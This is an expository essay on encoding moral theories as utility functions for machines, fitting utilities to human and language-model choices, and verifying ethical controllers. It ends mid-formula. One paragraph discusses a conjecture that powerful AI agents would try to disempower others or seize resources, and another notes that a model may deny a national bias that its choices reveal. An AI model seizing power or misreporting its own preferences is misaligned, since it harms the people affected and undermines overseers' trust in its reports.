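A doctor has promised the only dose of a drug to each of two patients, and she believes that breaking a promise is always wrong. Whether she gives the drug to one patient, the other or neither, she breaks a promise, so every option is forbidden. But when the number of options is finite, at least one always has the highest utility, and a utility maximizer is permitted to choose it.

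Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible, so the equivalence thesis doesn't cover them. Brown also finds dilemmas implausible, but he regards their possibility as a real moral question. A thesis about all plausible theories becomes less interesting if its defenders must first settle that question in their own favour.

Martin Peterson proposes a circular ranking instead. If A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, then each option is outranked by another, so all three are forbidden. No utility function can reproduce this ranking, because A's number would have to be higher than itself. The ranking also needs at least three options, because if the doctor could only choose which of two patients gets the dose, each outcome would have to outrank the other.

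Changing the verdict rule works better. If each broken promise has a utility of −1 and an act is permissible only when its total is at least 0, all of the doctor's options are forbidden, which matches her judgment. Giving the dose to one patient still scores higher (−1) than giving it to neither (−2), because it breaks one promise instead of two. A machine in her position needs that comparison because it has to choose one of the options.

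A utility function cannot represent incomparable options, for a different reason. A trustee who can give a legacy to a hospice or a school might think neither choice is better. Someone then offers to add $100 if the money goes to the hospice. The trustee prefers the hospice with the extra $100 to the hospice without it, but still doesn't think it better than the school. A utility function would have to give the two original options equal utility, because neither is better, so it would rank the hospice with the extra $100 above the school.

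The consequentializer can allow an incomplete ranking and permit any option that no alternative beats. Brown thinks this is the right way to understand maximizing when some options are incomparable. If he promises a visitor one of Britain's unsurpassed sights and takes her to Salisbury Cathedral, she can't complain merely because Stonehenge and the cathedral are incomparable. But he points out that the verdicts no longer determine the ranking, because any tie could become a case of incomparability without changing what is permissible.

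A program can represent the trustee's view with two utility functions, one that favours the hospice and one that favours the school by more than the extra $100 is worth. The program forbids an option only if some alternative is better on both functions. This reproduces her judgments, but the program still needs another way to choose between the hospice and the school.

### Absolute priorities over a continuum

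Some theories give one concern absolute priority over another. *Going Algorithmic* suggests that a consequentialist can copy an absolute ban on murder by giving murder an infinite negative value. But if one murder and two murders both have a value of minus infinity, the function can't rank two as worse. Dreier's recipe uses a "lexically prior" weight, which compares murders first and considers anything else only to break ties. Ordinary numbers can do this if murders come in whole numbers and the value of everything else stays between 0 and 1. The utility is that value minus the number of murders.

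A utility function can't reproduce a strict priority of one concern over another when the more important concern can vary continuously. Suppose a nurse thinks that any reduction in a patient's pain, however small, matters more than whether the staff get an afternoon off. Let pain be any real number from 0 to 1. For each level of pain, the outcome with the afternoon off must have a higher utility than the one without it, leaving a gap between the two utilities. The gaps for different levels of pain can't overlap, because both outcomes with less pain rank above both outcomes with more. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of pain would need a different fraction. There are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no utility function can represent the nurse's ranking.

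This doesn't contradict the argument in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, which covers only countable sets of histories, or Brown's definition, which requires a complete ranking of worlds but doesn't mention numbers. The consequentializer can therefore use pairs of numbers, comparing pain first and the afternoon off second. The utility classes in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* work similarly.

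If a program records only finitely many levels of pain, such as 1,000 equal steps, it can rank all certain outcomes as the nurse does by subtracting 1 for each step of pain and adding 0.5 for the afternoon off. But if it averages these utilities, it will accept a 40% chance of one more step of pain in exchange for the afternoon off, because −0.4 + 0.5 is greater than 0. The nurse would refuse. With a larger penalty for pain, the program would still accept some smaller risk, as with the self-driving car's shortcut.

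### Duties that differ between agents

Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. Many people think he should keep his promise. A function that counts broken promises gives −1 if he breaks it and −2 if he doesn't, so it ranks breaking it higher. Giving Abe's promise more weight doesn't help, because Bert would then have to break his own promise whenever that allowed Abe to keep his, and by the same judgment Bert should keep his own. Abe and Bert therefore need opposite rankings of the world where only Abe keeps his promise and the world where only Bert does.

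The usual reply, which draws on Amartya Sen, is to give each person a separate ranking. The world where Abe keeps his promise is then better relative to Abe, though not necessarily better for him, since keeping the promise may leave him much worse off. In a logical language, the utility function gets an extra argument for the agent. *Going Algorithmic* notes that it may need one for the time as well, because deontologists typically don't allow Abe to break a promise today to keep two of his own next week. Each extra argument makes the function fit more theories and predict less. A function with arguments for the agent, the time and the menu barely differs from the trivial construction.

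Brown thinks that separate rankings give up the central consequentialist idea, because they leave no single thing that everyone should maximize. Others deny that a consequentialist needs separate rankings. Howard's *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* defends a consequentialist theory on which value is the same for all agents but each may still have constraints on their own acts. Dougherty's *Agent-neutral deontology* (2013) argues that some versions of deontology are agent-neutral, so deontologists and consequentialists need not disagree about verdicts.

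A designer with one robot can avoid most of this dispute by including the atom "this robot breaks a promise". With several robots, giving each its own ranking can make them all do worse. Suppose two robots have each made three promises. Each robot can keep one of its promises by itself, or break it to let the other robot keep the two that robot can't keep alone. If each robot minimizes its own broken promises, it keeps the one it controls, whatever the other does. Together they then break four promises, when they would have broken only two if each had broken the promise it controlled.

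### Impossibility theorems and uncertain objectives

The examples so far concern one theory at a time. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that widely shared moral intuitions can't all fit into one complete ranking, and that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives therefore shouldn't maximize a utility function. He relies on population ethics, which compares outcomes that differ in who exists and how many people there are. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems in this field, including one with these four conditions:

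- **Quality:** there is a perfectly equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Dominance addition:** making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make an outcome worse.
- **Inequality aversion:** take any high, middle and low levels of welfare. For any group at the high level, there is a larger group at the low level such that it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups had the middle level.
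- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two perfectly equal populations have the same size, the one with higher welfare is better.

Each condition seems reasonable, but together they rank populations in a cycle. For example, let welfare levels of 1, 2 and 3 all count as very low, let P be the population whose existence the quality condition guarantees, and let a million people be enough for the inequality aversion condition to apply.

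| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| P | 10 people at 100 |
| Q | 10 people at 101 and 1,000,000 at 1 |
| R | 1,000,010 people at 2 |
| T | 1,000,010 people at 3 |

By dominance addition, Q is at least as good as P. By inequality aversion, R is at least as good as Q, and by egalitarian dominance, T is better than R. By the quality condition, P is at least as good as T. A utility function would therefore need

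u(P) ≤ u(Q) ≤ u(R) < u(T) ≤ u(P),

which would make u(P) smaller than itself. Any particular function has to give up one of the conditions. Total welfare is 1,000 in P and 3,000,030 in T, so a function that adds up welfare violates the quality condition. Average welfare falls from 100 in P to about 1 in Q, so a function that takes the average violates dominance addition.

Eckersley considers several responses to this problem. Learning the function from human feedback doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking, because people's answers to a series of comparisons can contain the same circle. Some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions. Michael Huemer, for example, argues that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a conclusion into a powerful system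 while people disagree so much about it.

He proposes uncertain objectives instead. In one version, the ranking leaves some outcomes incomparable. At least two of the four comparisons in the circle must then be uncertain. If only the comparison between P and T were uncertain, the other three would imply by transitivity that T is better than P, so that comparison would be certain too.

The other version assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four comparisons, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. In general, at least one comparison in a circle of n + 1 has a probability of violation of at least 1/(n + 1). If a system reports near certainty about every comparison in such a circle, its reports can't come from probabilities over consistent rankings.

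The theorem is a strong argument against false confidence but a weaker one against utility functions in particular, because it applies to any complete and transitive ranking, whether or not anyone represents it with numbers. An uncertain machine also still needs a way to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, and concedes that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing also affects people. If the machine treats uncertain options as equally good, its ranking becomes complete again. If it always picks whichever of two options is more likely to be better, its choices can form a cycle, as with the three tuberculosis treatments.

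Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with open-ended objectives they are certain of will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't do so unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either claim. The second is doubtful because control over resources is useful for almost any objective, so an agent that doesn't know which objective is right could still have a reason to seize resources.

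### Same verdicts, different reasons

*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* treats whether we should consequentialize a theory as a more important question than whether we can. A theory's consequentialist counterpart has to match its verdicts but not its explanation of them. Consider a religious theory on which acts are wrong because God forbids them through the Ten Commandments. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, its counterpart ranks outcomes where the agent breaks a commandment below those where the agent doesn't. Both theories forbid murder, but on the counterpart it is wrong because its outcome ranks lower, not because God forbids it.

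Dreier considers such differences a matter of notation, like giving the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. W. D. Ross and E. F. Carritt thought that the order of explanation matters, and that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad only because it is wrong. Portmore takes the opposite view and derives reasons for acting from reasons for preferring outcomes. Both sides can agree on every verdict, so verdicts can't settle this dispute. The same construction works for other theories. A Kantian can match utilitarianism's verdicts by saying that people show proper respect for humanity exactly when they maximize happiness, though few would say this makes Kant a utilitarian.

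Seth Lazar has a practical reason to consequentialize. A utility function lets him use decision theory to apply his duty-based theory when people don't know all the facts. For this purpose, the function has to do more than match the theory's verdicts, though it doesn't have to explain the duties. The trivial construction gives 1 to every permissible act and 0 to every forbidden one, so a small lie and a murder both get 0. If one act has a 20% chance of turning out to be a small lie and another has a 10% chance of turning out to be a murder, their average utilities are 0.8 and 0.9. A program that maximizes average utility would choose the act that risks murder. To avoid this, the designer has to know how serious each wrong is, which a list of permissible acts doesn't show.

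Reasons also matter when a machine has to judge a new case. Suppose one function penalizes breaking a promise and another penalizes disappointing someone who relied on it. Both can give the same verdicts on a set of test cases about promises between living people. But if a man promises his dying friend to look after her garden, and nobody else knows about it, only the first function penalizes him for breaking his word after she dies.

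## Fitting utilities to people's moral judgments

Even if some utility function could reproduce a person's moral judgments, someone still has to find the numbers. A designer can choose them, as Lindner and colleagues did when they assigned −1 to Mr. Smith's false belief and 5 to his health, or count deaths, as they did in the trolley and boat cases. A researcher can also estimate utilities from people's judgments. Only estimation starts from evidence about those judgments, but researchers can test chosen or counted numbers against such evidence afterwards.

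### Estimating utilities from choices

Most people can't say whether losing a finger has a utility of −3 or −4, but they can say whether it is worse than breaking an arm. Researchers therefore usually ask for comparisons between two outcomes. Since answers vary, the utilities have to predict probabilities. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))).

Equal utilities give a probability of one half. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Solving for the difference gives

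u(x) − u(y) = ln [P / (1 − P)],

the logarithm of the odds that someone chooses x.

Suppose 100 people compare three injuries. Eighty would rather break an arm than lose a finger, and 90 would rather lose a finger than a hand. The odds are 4 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the differences in utility are ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and ln 9 ≈ 2.20. If losing a hand has a utility of 0, losing a finger has 2.20 and breaking an arm has 3.58. The model predicts that people will choose a broken arm over a lost hand with odds of 36 to 1, or 97% of the time, and the researcher can check this. If only 85 people choose the broken arm, no three utilities match all the percentages, and the usual method picks the utilities that make the whole set of answers most probable.

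As on any interval scale, the zero is arbitrary. The inconsistency of the answers sets the unit, so a large difference means that people reliably choose x over y, not necessarily that they think x is much better. Almost everyone prefers one paper cut to two, and one death to five, so both differences come out very large. If the answers are unanimous, the best-fitting difference is infinite.

The ratios between differences also depend on the formula. In a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ with variance σ², and

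P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two variances always add up to 1, the injuries are 0.84 and 1.28 apart. The larger gap is then 1.52 times the smaller one, compared with 1.59 times in the Bradley–Terry model. Thurstone's model predicts 98% for the third comparison instead of 97%, so it would take a great many answers to tell the two apart. Comparisons can therefore support a claim to have the same ranking as someone, but a claim to have the same ratios of differences partly rests on an assumed curve. Gambles can provide a separate check on the ratios.

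The fitted numbers also cover only the outcomes on the list. The utilities of breaking an arm and of losing a finger don't determine the utility of both happening, so the researcher still needs an extension rule.

### Which dilemmas people find difficult

HERA's designers choose its utilities, and one experiment has compared the resulting verdicts with people's responses. In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017) hypothesized that people find a dilemma harder when HERA's utilitarian and Pareto principles disagree about it. The two principles disagree about the trolley case but agree about the boat case. A third case, in which treating a pregnant woman would save her triplets but kill her, has the same structure as the trolley case.

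Sixty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each saw all three possible pairs of dilemmas. For each pair, they picked the harder decision, given that they should aim to save lives.

| Pair | First is harder | Second is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy and trolley | 30 | 30 |
| Pregnancy and boat | 38 | 22 |
| Trolley and boat | 44 | 16 |

The three results fit the hypothesis, but they aren't equally strong. If people had no tendency either way, a split as uneven as 44 to 16 would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. For 38 to 22, the paper reports p ≤ .05, but an exact two-sided test gives about .052. The even split is weak evidence that the first two dilemmas are equally difficult, because a sample of 60 would detect a true preference of 60% to 40% only about a quarter of the time.

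Participants also rated how much harder their chosen dilemma was, from 0 (hardly) to 100 (extremely). Within each pair, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. The averages were highest for the pregnancy and trolley pair, at 72 among those who picked the pregnancy and 60 among those who picked the trolley. For the trolley and boat pair, they were 50 and 44. If participants read the scale as it was worded, many saw a large difference between the two dilemmas that the theory treats as alike, and disagreed about which was harder.

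The study supports the causal model's distinction between a victim who would have died anyway and one who would have lived. *Dual processes and moral conflict* offers related support from three studies, in which people were less confident and found decisions harder when utilitarian and deontological considerations conflicted. But the paper concerns a different pair of principles, so it doesn't test HERA's Pareto rule.

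The experiment barely tests the utilities themselves. With −2 and −40 for the trolley deaths instead of −1 and −5, the principles would still conflict over the trolley. Participants also saw only one dilemma of the boat's type, so some other feature of the boat story may have made it easier. Kuhnert and colleagues had modelled another dilemma of this type, in which the military can shoot down a hijacked plane before it hits a populated area, but they didn't test it. They also didn't ask in this part of the experiment whether any act was permissible, so someone could have found the boat decision easy because they thought throwing a person overboard was obviously wrong.

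Three dilemmas are too few to support Lindner and colleagues' later claim that the study showed the two principles disagree in "exactly those cases" that people rate as difficult. The lying robot would be a good further test. The principles disagree about it too, so the theory predicts that people would find it harder than throwing someone off a boat, which seems doubtful. Kuhnert and colleagues called for a replication with more participants and better balanced materials. *Causal Structure of Moral Dilemmas Predicts Perceived Difficulty of Making a Decision* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) appears to describe the same 60 people.

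### Learning utilities from ranked sentences

Larger-scale estimation began with text. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples for testing what language models know about morality. Its utilitarianism task has about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios. Paid workers wrote each pair and, judging as a typical American would, ranked the two scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. For instance, learning on one's birthday that one has cancer ranks above learning it on one's wedding day. Other workers then re-ranked the scenarios, and the researchers threw out those with substantial disagreement.

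A model for this task computes a number U(s) for each scenario s. If workers ranked s₁ above s₂, training reduces

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)),

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. This is the same estimation as with the injuries, except that a neural network calculates each utility from the words. It can therefore assign a number to a sentence that nobody has ever compared with anything.

The score is the percentage of pairs in the right order, so guessing gets 50%. The best model in 2020, ALBERT-xxlarge, scored 81.9% on the ordinary test and 67.4% on a harder one designed to keep models from relying on superficial cues. GPT-3, which was given only a few examples, scored 73.7% and 64.8%. *DecodingTrust* (2023) reported 95.5% for GPT-4 with a few examples. *JETHICS* (2025) reports more than 90% for GPT-4o on a Japanese counterpart. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) includes newer open models and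 reports a score of at least 0.87 out of 1 for Qwen3.5-27B in English.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, argue that the task doesn't measure utilitarianism. Only some utilitarians, the hedonists, think that pleasure and pain are all that matter. Other moral theories can also treat pleasure as relevant, so a model could rank these scenarios perfectly whichever theory it followed. This criticism is right. The task also never requires adding up utilities over several people or comparing an act with its alternatives, because each scenario is about how pleasant things are for one person.

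Later work has tended to keep the label anyway. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) raises the score of Llama 3.1-70B from 76% to 82% without human labels. It finds utilitarianism the hardest of the ETHICS tasks it tests and attributes the difficulty to having to combine consequences across people, which these pairs don't require. *Where Paths Split* (2026) uses the pairs to look for utilitarian reasoning inside language models, asking them which situation is "more pleasant from a utilitarian perspective".

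Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also relabelled 100 of the utilitarianism prompts and disagreed with the workers on 19% of the pairs. Both have training in academic philosophy and consider their labels more expert. This claim is less convincing here than it would be for a question about Kant, because the workers had to judge what a typical American would enjoy. GPT-4 matches the workers' ranking 95.5% of the time, compared with about 81% for the two philosophers, so a high score mainly means that a model has learned how these workers rank things.

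### What translation into logic adds and loses

ETHICS gives numbers to sentences instead of formulas, and some of the results would be impossible in a logic that treats equivalent formulas alike. Hendrycks and colleagues examined the utilities of RoBERTa-large, another model they had trained on the pairs:

| Scenario | Utility |
|---|---|
| My cup is half full. | 0.2 |
| My cup is half empty. | −1.7 |
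| I won $100,000. | 15.2 |
| I won $101,000. | 14.9 |

It also ranked everyone on Earth dying above the narrator having a severe car accident.

Translation into logic can repair the first mistake. If both cup sentences become the same formula, or two formulas that an axiom makes equivalent, they must have the same utility. This doesn't help with the prizes, because winning exactly $100,000 and exactly $101,000 are different outcomes. The designer has to add an axiom that winning more money is at least as good as winning less, and a prover can then apply it to every amount. Training on more pairs might correct the utilities of these two sums but leave the same mistake in others.

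A formula leaves out most of the background knowledge a reader uses to understand a sentence. In one pair of scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, someone eats either a sour apple or a Tide pod, a capsule of laundry detergent. A language model can learn from its training text that detergent is poisonous, but if a logical atom represents eating the capsule, someone has to add that fact as an axiom. Sometimes the sentence itself lacks information. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin found that 17% of the utilitarianism prompts they examined needed more context, and anyone turning those prompts into formulas would have to invent the missing facts or leave them unspecified.

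The translator also has to decide which sentences mean the same thing before logic can enforce equal treatment of them. "My cup is half empty" may suggest, unlike "My cup is half full", that the drink is running out. If so, the two sentences describe different situations and need different atoms, and there is nothing wrong with giving them different utilities.

### Utilities in language models' choices

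Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, apply the method to the choices that language models make. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented pairs of these outcomes to 23 models and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They fitted Thurstone's model to these choices, with a separate mean and variance for each outcome.

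The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, the probability that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also included lotteries among the outcomes. In more capable models, a lottery's fitted utility was closer to the average utility of its possible results, which is evidence that the distances between utilities are meaningful as well as their order. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

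The most striking results are exchange rates. For N units of a good X, such as lives in a particular country, Mazeika and colleagues fit the curve

U(N) = a · ln N + b,

with a separate a and b for each good. They conclude that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although if asked outright it may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

An extreme exchange rate can come from a slight national bias in a model that hardly responds to the number of lives. If a is the same for two countries, the numbers of lives with equal utility are in the ratio e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between the two values of b. A ten-to-one rate requires a Δb of about 2.3 when a is 1, but only 0.23 when a is 0.1. With the smaller values, and variances that add up to 1, a model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 59% of the time, and would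 choose ten lives over one in the same country equally often. The logarithm also makes the step from one life to two as large as the step from 1,000 to 2,000, so the utilities don't give each additional life equal weight.

#### How stable the choices are

Several later papers examine whether such choices depend on the outcomes or on how the question presents them. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair of outcomes in both orders and combine the answers. If a model answers "A" regardless of the content, the combined result is 50–50, which looks like indifference.

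This kind of bias persists. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates what models would pay for particular features and finds that the order of the options affects every model for which it could fit utilities. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tests 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. At some time horizons, changing the labels from a and b to x and y made almost no difference to most models, but at others, several model families were sensitive to both the labels and the order.

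*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explains why a good fit to a single question doesn't show that a model maximizes utility. When a model has to answer with one token (a word or part of a word), it turns its internal scores for "A" and "B" into probabilities using the same formula as a standard utility model. Even a model that responded only to the letters would therefore look like a utility maximizer with some noise. The fit is meaningful only if an outcome keeps its score when it changes position or appears with different alternatives, and the paper finds that coherent choices about economic content don't guarantee this.

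Forcing a choice can also hide a model's refusal to answer. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated an earlier study of models' answers to trolley problems, using four OpenAI models and several wordings of the prompt. GPT-4o had seemed less utilitarian than other models because the question "Should I…?" often triggered a safety refusal. When the prompt instead asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four models tended to give the utilitarian answer. On the footbridge dilemma, models that reason before answering were more utilitarian than the others, but they often refused to answer or rejected pushing the person.

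A deeper problem is that a model's choices can form a cycle, which no single set of utilities can reproduce. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open models every pair from lists of 50 items, in both orders and with four wordings. One task, based on the Moral Machine experiment about self-driving cars, asked which of two people to sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete.

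Under models like Bradley–Terry, if x beats y 80% of the time and y beats z 90% of the time, x must beat z at least 90% of the time. Chawla and colleagues tested whether the choices violated this property. In nearly every combination of tested model and task, violations were larger than random variation could explain, and significant violations remained when the wording and order were fixed. They conclude that no single ranking with noise can account for the choices.

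This argument is a little too strong as a reply to *Utility Engineering*. The rule holds when every outcome has the same noise variance, but Mazeika and colleagues let the variance differ between outcomes. Suppose x, y and z have means of 1, 0 and −1 and variances of 1, almost 0 and 8. Then x beats y 84% of the time and y beats z 64% of the time, but x beats z only 75% of the time. A single ranking can therefore break the rule, but it can't produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, because in Thurstone's model the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Model size may also explain part of the disagreement, since Chawla and colleagues tested models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, and Mazeika and colleagues found the fewest cycles in the largest models.

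Chawla and colleagues propose a mixture. For each comparison, the model uses ranking k with probability π_k, and the overall chance of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = Σ π_k · [ α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) · σ(θ_ik − θ_jk) ],

where θ_ik is item i's score in ranking k and α_k is the chance of a purely random answer. Each ranking is consistent, but together they can produce a cycle, as the three groups of patients did with their treatments. In most cases the mixture predicted comparisons it had not seen at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and on a factual task about how long radioactive isotopes last.

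Several rankings don't necessarily reflect several sets of values, though. When asked which city has more people, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Population is a matter of fact, so this difference doesn't reflect different values. Chawla and colleagues call it structured confusion. Some of the moral rankings could be confusion too. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't confirmed the rankings by any independent method, such as examining the models' internal activity.

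### Utilities that depend on more than the outcome

A poor fit can also result from assigning utilities to the wrong things. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, argue that a function of outcomes alone can't match human intuitions. They start from the principle in cybernetics, the study of control systems, that a controller needs enough different responses for the situations it meets. People's moral judgments vary with who acts, what they do and to whom, and also from one person to another. A function U(s′) depends only on the resulting state s′. Many people would throw the switch but not push the man off the footbridge, although one person dies and five live in both cases.

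Aliman and Kester draw on a psychological theory on which an act seems more immoral the more clearly someone sees an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. They also cite research suggesting that feelings, bodily states and memories play a part in every moral judgment. They therefore propose a function

U_x(s, a, s′),

which gives the value that person x assigns to moving from state s to state s′ by action a. A further argument for time would allow x's judgments to change.

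Their argument works if s′ leaves out how the result came about. But consequentializers use a broad notion of consequences, which lets s′ include "someone pushed a man off a bridge", so U(s′) can differ between the push and the switch. U(s′) still can't represent a disagreement between two people about the same full description, so the case for including x is stronger than the case for including a.

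Fitting the new function takes far more data. The trolley case has eight worlds, so U(s′) needs eight numbers. With two actions, there are 8 × 2 × 8 = 128 transitions for each person, even before accounting for time. Many of these are impossible, but a realistic case has many more worlds. Aliman and Kester admit that having people rate every transition would not scale. Researchers therefore have to assume some structure, such as additivity, which people's judgments may also violate.

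### Mixtures of moral theories

Another way to handle varied judgments is to use several moral theories at once. *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes each case with weights for consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology that add up to 1. For example, withholding information from a patient might prevent distress, follow a hospital's rules and protect someone vulnerable, so all three theories could receive some weight.

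Aijaz and colleagues assembled 450 cases, 30 for each of 15 more specific theories such as act utilitarianism and the ethics of care. Their program identified the theory behind a case with 88.89% accuracy, but this doesn't show how well the weights predict what people consider right or wrong. Most of the cases came from online forums. Where the researchers couldn't find enough, they had the language model DeepSeek write more from a prompt that explained the theory to be illustrated, so the cases may be easier to classify than ordinary ones.

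The weights don't produce a verdict either. Suppose the footbridge dilemma is 60% consequentialist and 40% deontological. To decide whether to push the man, a program still needs a number for how many lives outweigh one violation of a duty, and the percentages don't provide it. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) comes closer to predicting judgments. It combined models trained separately on the ETHICS tasks for different theories. The combination matched commonsense verdicts better than any of the separate models, which all did better than chance but had fairly low accuracy.

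### Disagreement between judges

Chawla and colleagues also apply their mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine and find three rankings. The main one accounts for 59% of comparisons and favors children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors doctors, executives and other high-status people over children. The third accounts for the remaining 15% and has almost no correlation with the choices of Gemma 4 31B, the model closest to the main human pattern. These percentages are shares of comparisons rather than people, and the same person could use different rankings on different occasions.

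Fitting one utility function hides this division. Suppose the first ranking always saves a child over an executive, the second always does the reverse, and the third picks each half the time. The child survives in 59 + 7.5 = 66.5% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry difference is ln(66.5 / 33.5) ≈ 0.69. This difference suggests a mild preference for the child, although most of the answers come from two firm and opposite views and none come from a mild preference. A self-driving car with a utility difference of 0.69 would save the child every time, and its designers would have no sign that a quarter of the judgments firmly favored the executive.

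ETHICS avoids the problem by leaving out disputed cases, which makes its labels more reliable but gives a model no disputed cases to learn from. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 contentious stories and tested whether a model's uncertainty could distinguish them from clear ones. The best model scored 69% on a measure where chance is 50%. Their workers came from English-speaking countries. Annotators in India agreed with 93.9% of the labels on the commonsense test, so even the labels on undisputed cases depend somewhat on who is judging.

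One person's judgments can also change from one question to the next. *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* discusses experiments in which judging one dilemma changed people's verdict on the next, often in one order but not in the reverse. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a survey in which 15 people rated the harm of two pairs of prompts that meant the same but used different words. The average ratings within a pair differed by 17.7 points out of 100. Only about 13% of participants shifted by 15 points or more, so a couple of them must have shifted by much more than that. With so few people and only one of the two differences statistically significant, the survey only justifies running a larger one. *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* gives a more specific reason for caution, because a researcher who shows everyone the dilemmas in the same order may fit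 utilities to the effect of that order as well as to people's values.

Fitting a separate function to each person and averaging the results doesn't remove the difficulty, because the unit of each function depends on how consistently that person answers. Suppose Ann saves the child over the executive 99% of the time, and Ben saves the executive 80% of the time. Ann's utility difference is ln 99 ≈ 4.6 in favour of the child, Ben's is ln 4 ≈ 1.4 in favour of the executive, and the average favours the child by 1.6. Ann has more than three times Ben's influence on the average, but we can't tell from their answers alone whether she cares more about the choice or just answers more consistently.

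## What a formal proof shows about a system's values

Whether designers choose a machine's utilities or estimate them from people's judgments, they may want a proof that the machine has the right values. For a trolley controller with utilities of −1 for d1 and −5 for d5, that could mean any of these claims:

- The system acts on its utility assignment. Whenever one option has a higher total than the other, the controller takes it.
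- The assignment entails a given verdict. With −1 and −5, throwing the switch is permissible and refraining is forbidden.
- The assignment agrees with the judgments of some agent. The railway's passengers, for example, also think that the switch should be thrown.

From the controller's code, its numbers and the rule for turning them into verdicts, a prover can determine whether the controller follows its numbers and what it permits. These premises don't show whether the passengers agree, because they contain nothing about the passengers. A prover could derive agreement from a list of the passengers' judgments, but somebody has to find out whether the list is accurate. The controller whose owner entered −10 for a person he disliked could follow its numbers perfectly, and a prover could confirm that it lets five people die.

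A single entailed verdict that the passengers reject shows that the assignment doesn't match their judgments. Establishing that it does match is harder, because the passengers could accept a hundred verdicts and still reject the next one.

In the slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis asks what is left to prove once "stakeholders" have approved a system's rules or utilities. One of her examples is an autonomous aircraft that chooses between emergency plans using a ranking of ethical concerns. In one check, the plans were anonymous and software tried every combination of violated concerns to confirm that the aircraft always chose the least unethical plan, which tests whether it obeys its ranking. Another check used particular plans and confirmed that the aircraft landed on a road only if no field was available, which tests what the ranking entails. Neither check shows that the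 people on the ground would rank the concerns the same way.

### Utilities that change with context

*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) applies such checks to systems whose utilities change. In one example, a house saves energy by turning off lights. Having the lights off has a utility of 1, while poor visibility has a utility of −10 in the evening but 0 at night, when people don't need to see. Turning off a lamp therefore has a total utility of −9 in the evening and 1 at night, so the house waits until night.

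Each context has a guard formula, such as "it is night", and an update function that changes some of the utilities when the guard is true. In each cycle, Juno, the reimplementation of HERA, updates its beliefs from its sensors, restores the default utilities and applies every update whose guard is true according to those beliefs. It then builds a HERA model, finds the permissible actions and carries out one of them, or does nothing if there are none. Juno therefore never takes an action that it has found impermissible under its ethical principle.

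The guards of several contexts can be true at once. Dennis and colleagues require such contexts to assign the same utility to any consequence they share, because otherwise the result would depend on the order of the updates.

A designer could get the same values from a fixed list of weighted goals by including the context in each formula, as in (people can see ∧ ¬night, 10). Guards are more convenient because a family can change one context without rewriting the rest. But the family may not foresee what happens when contexts overlap, and this is where model checking helps. A model checker is a program that searches all possible runs of a system for one that violates a given property. If it finds one, it returns that run as a counterexample. For Juno, it tries every combination of true and false guards and every sequence in which they can change. The property in the case study was

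□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate)),

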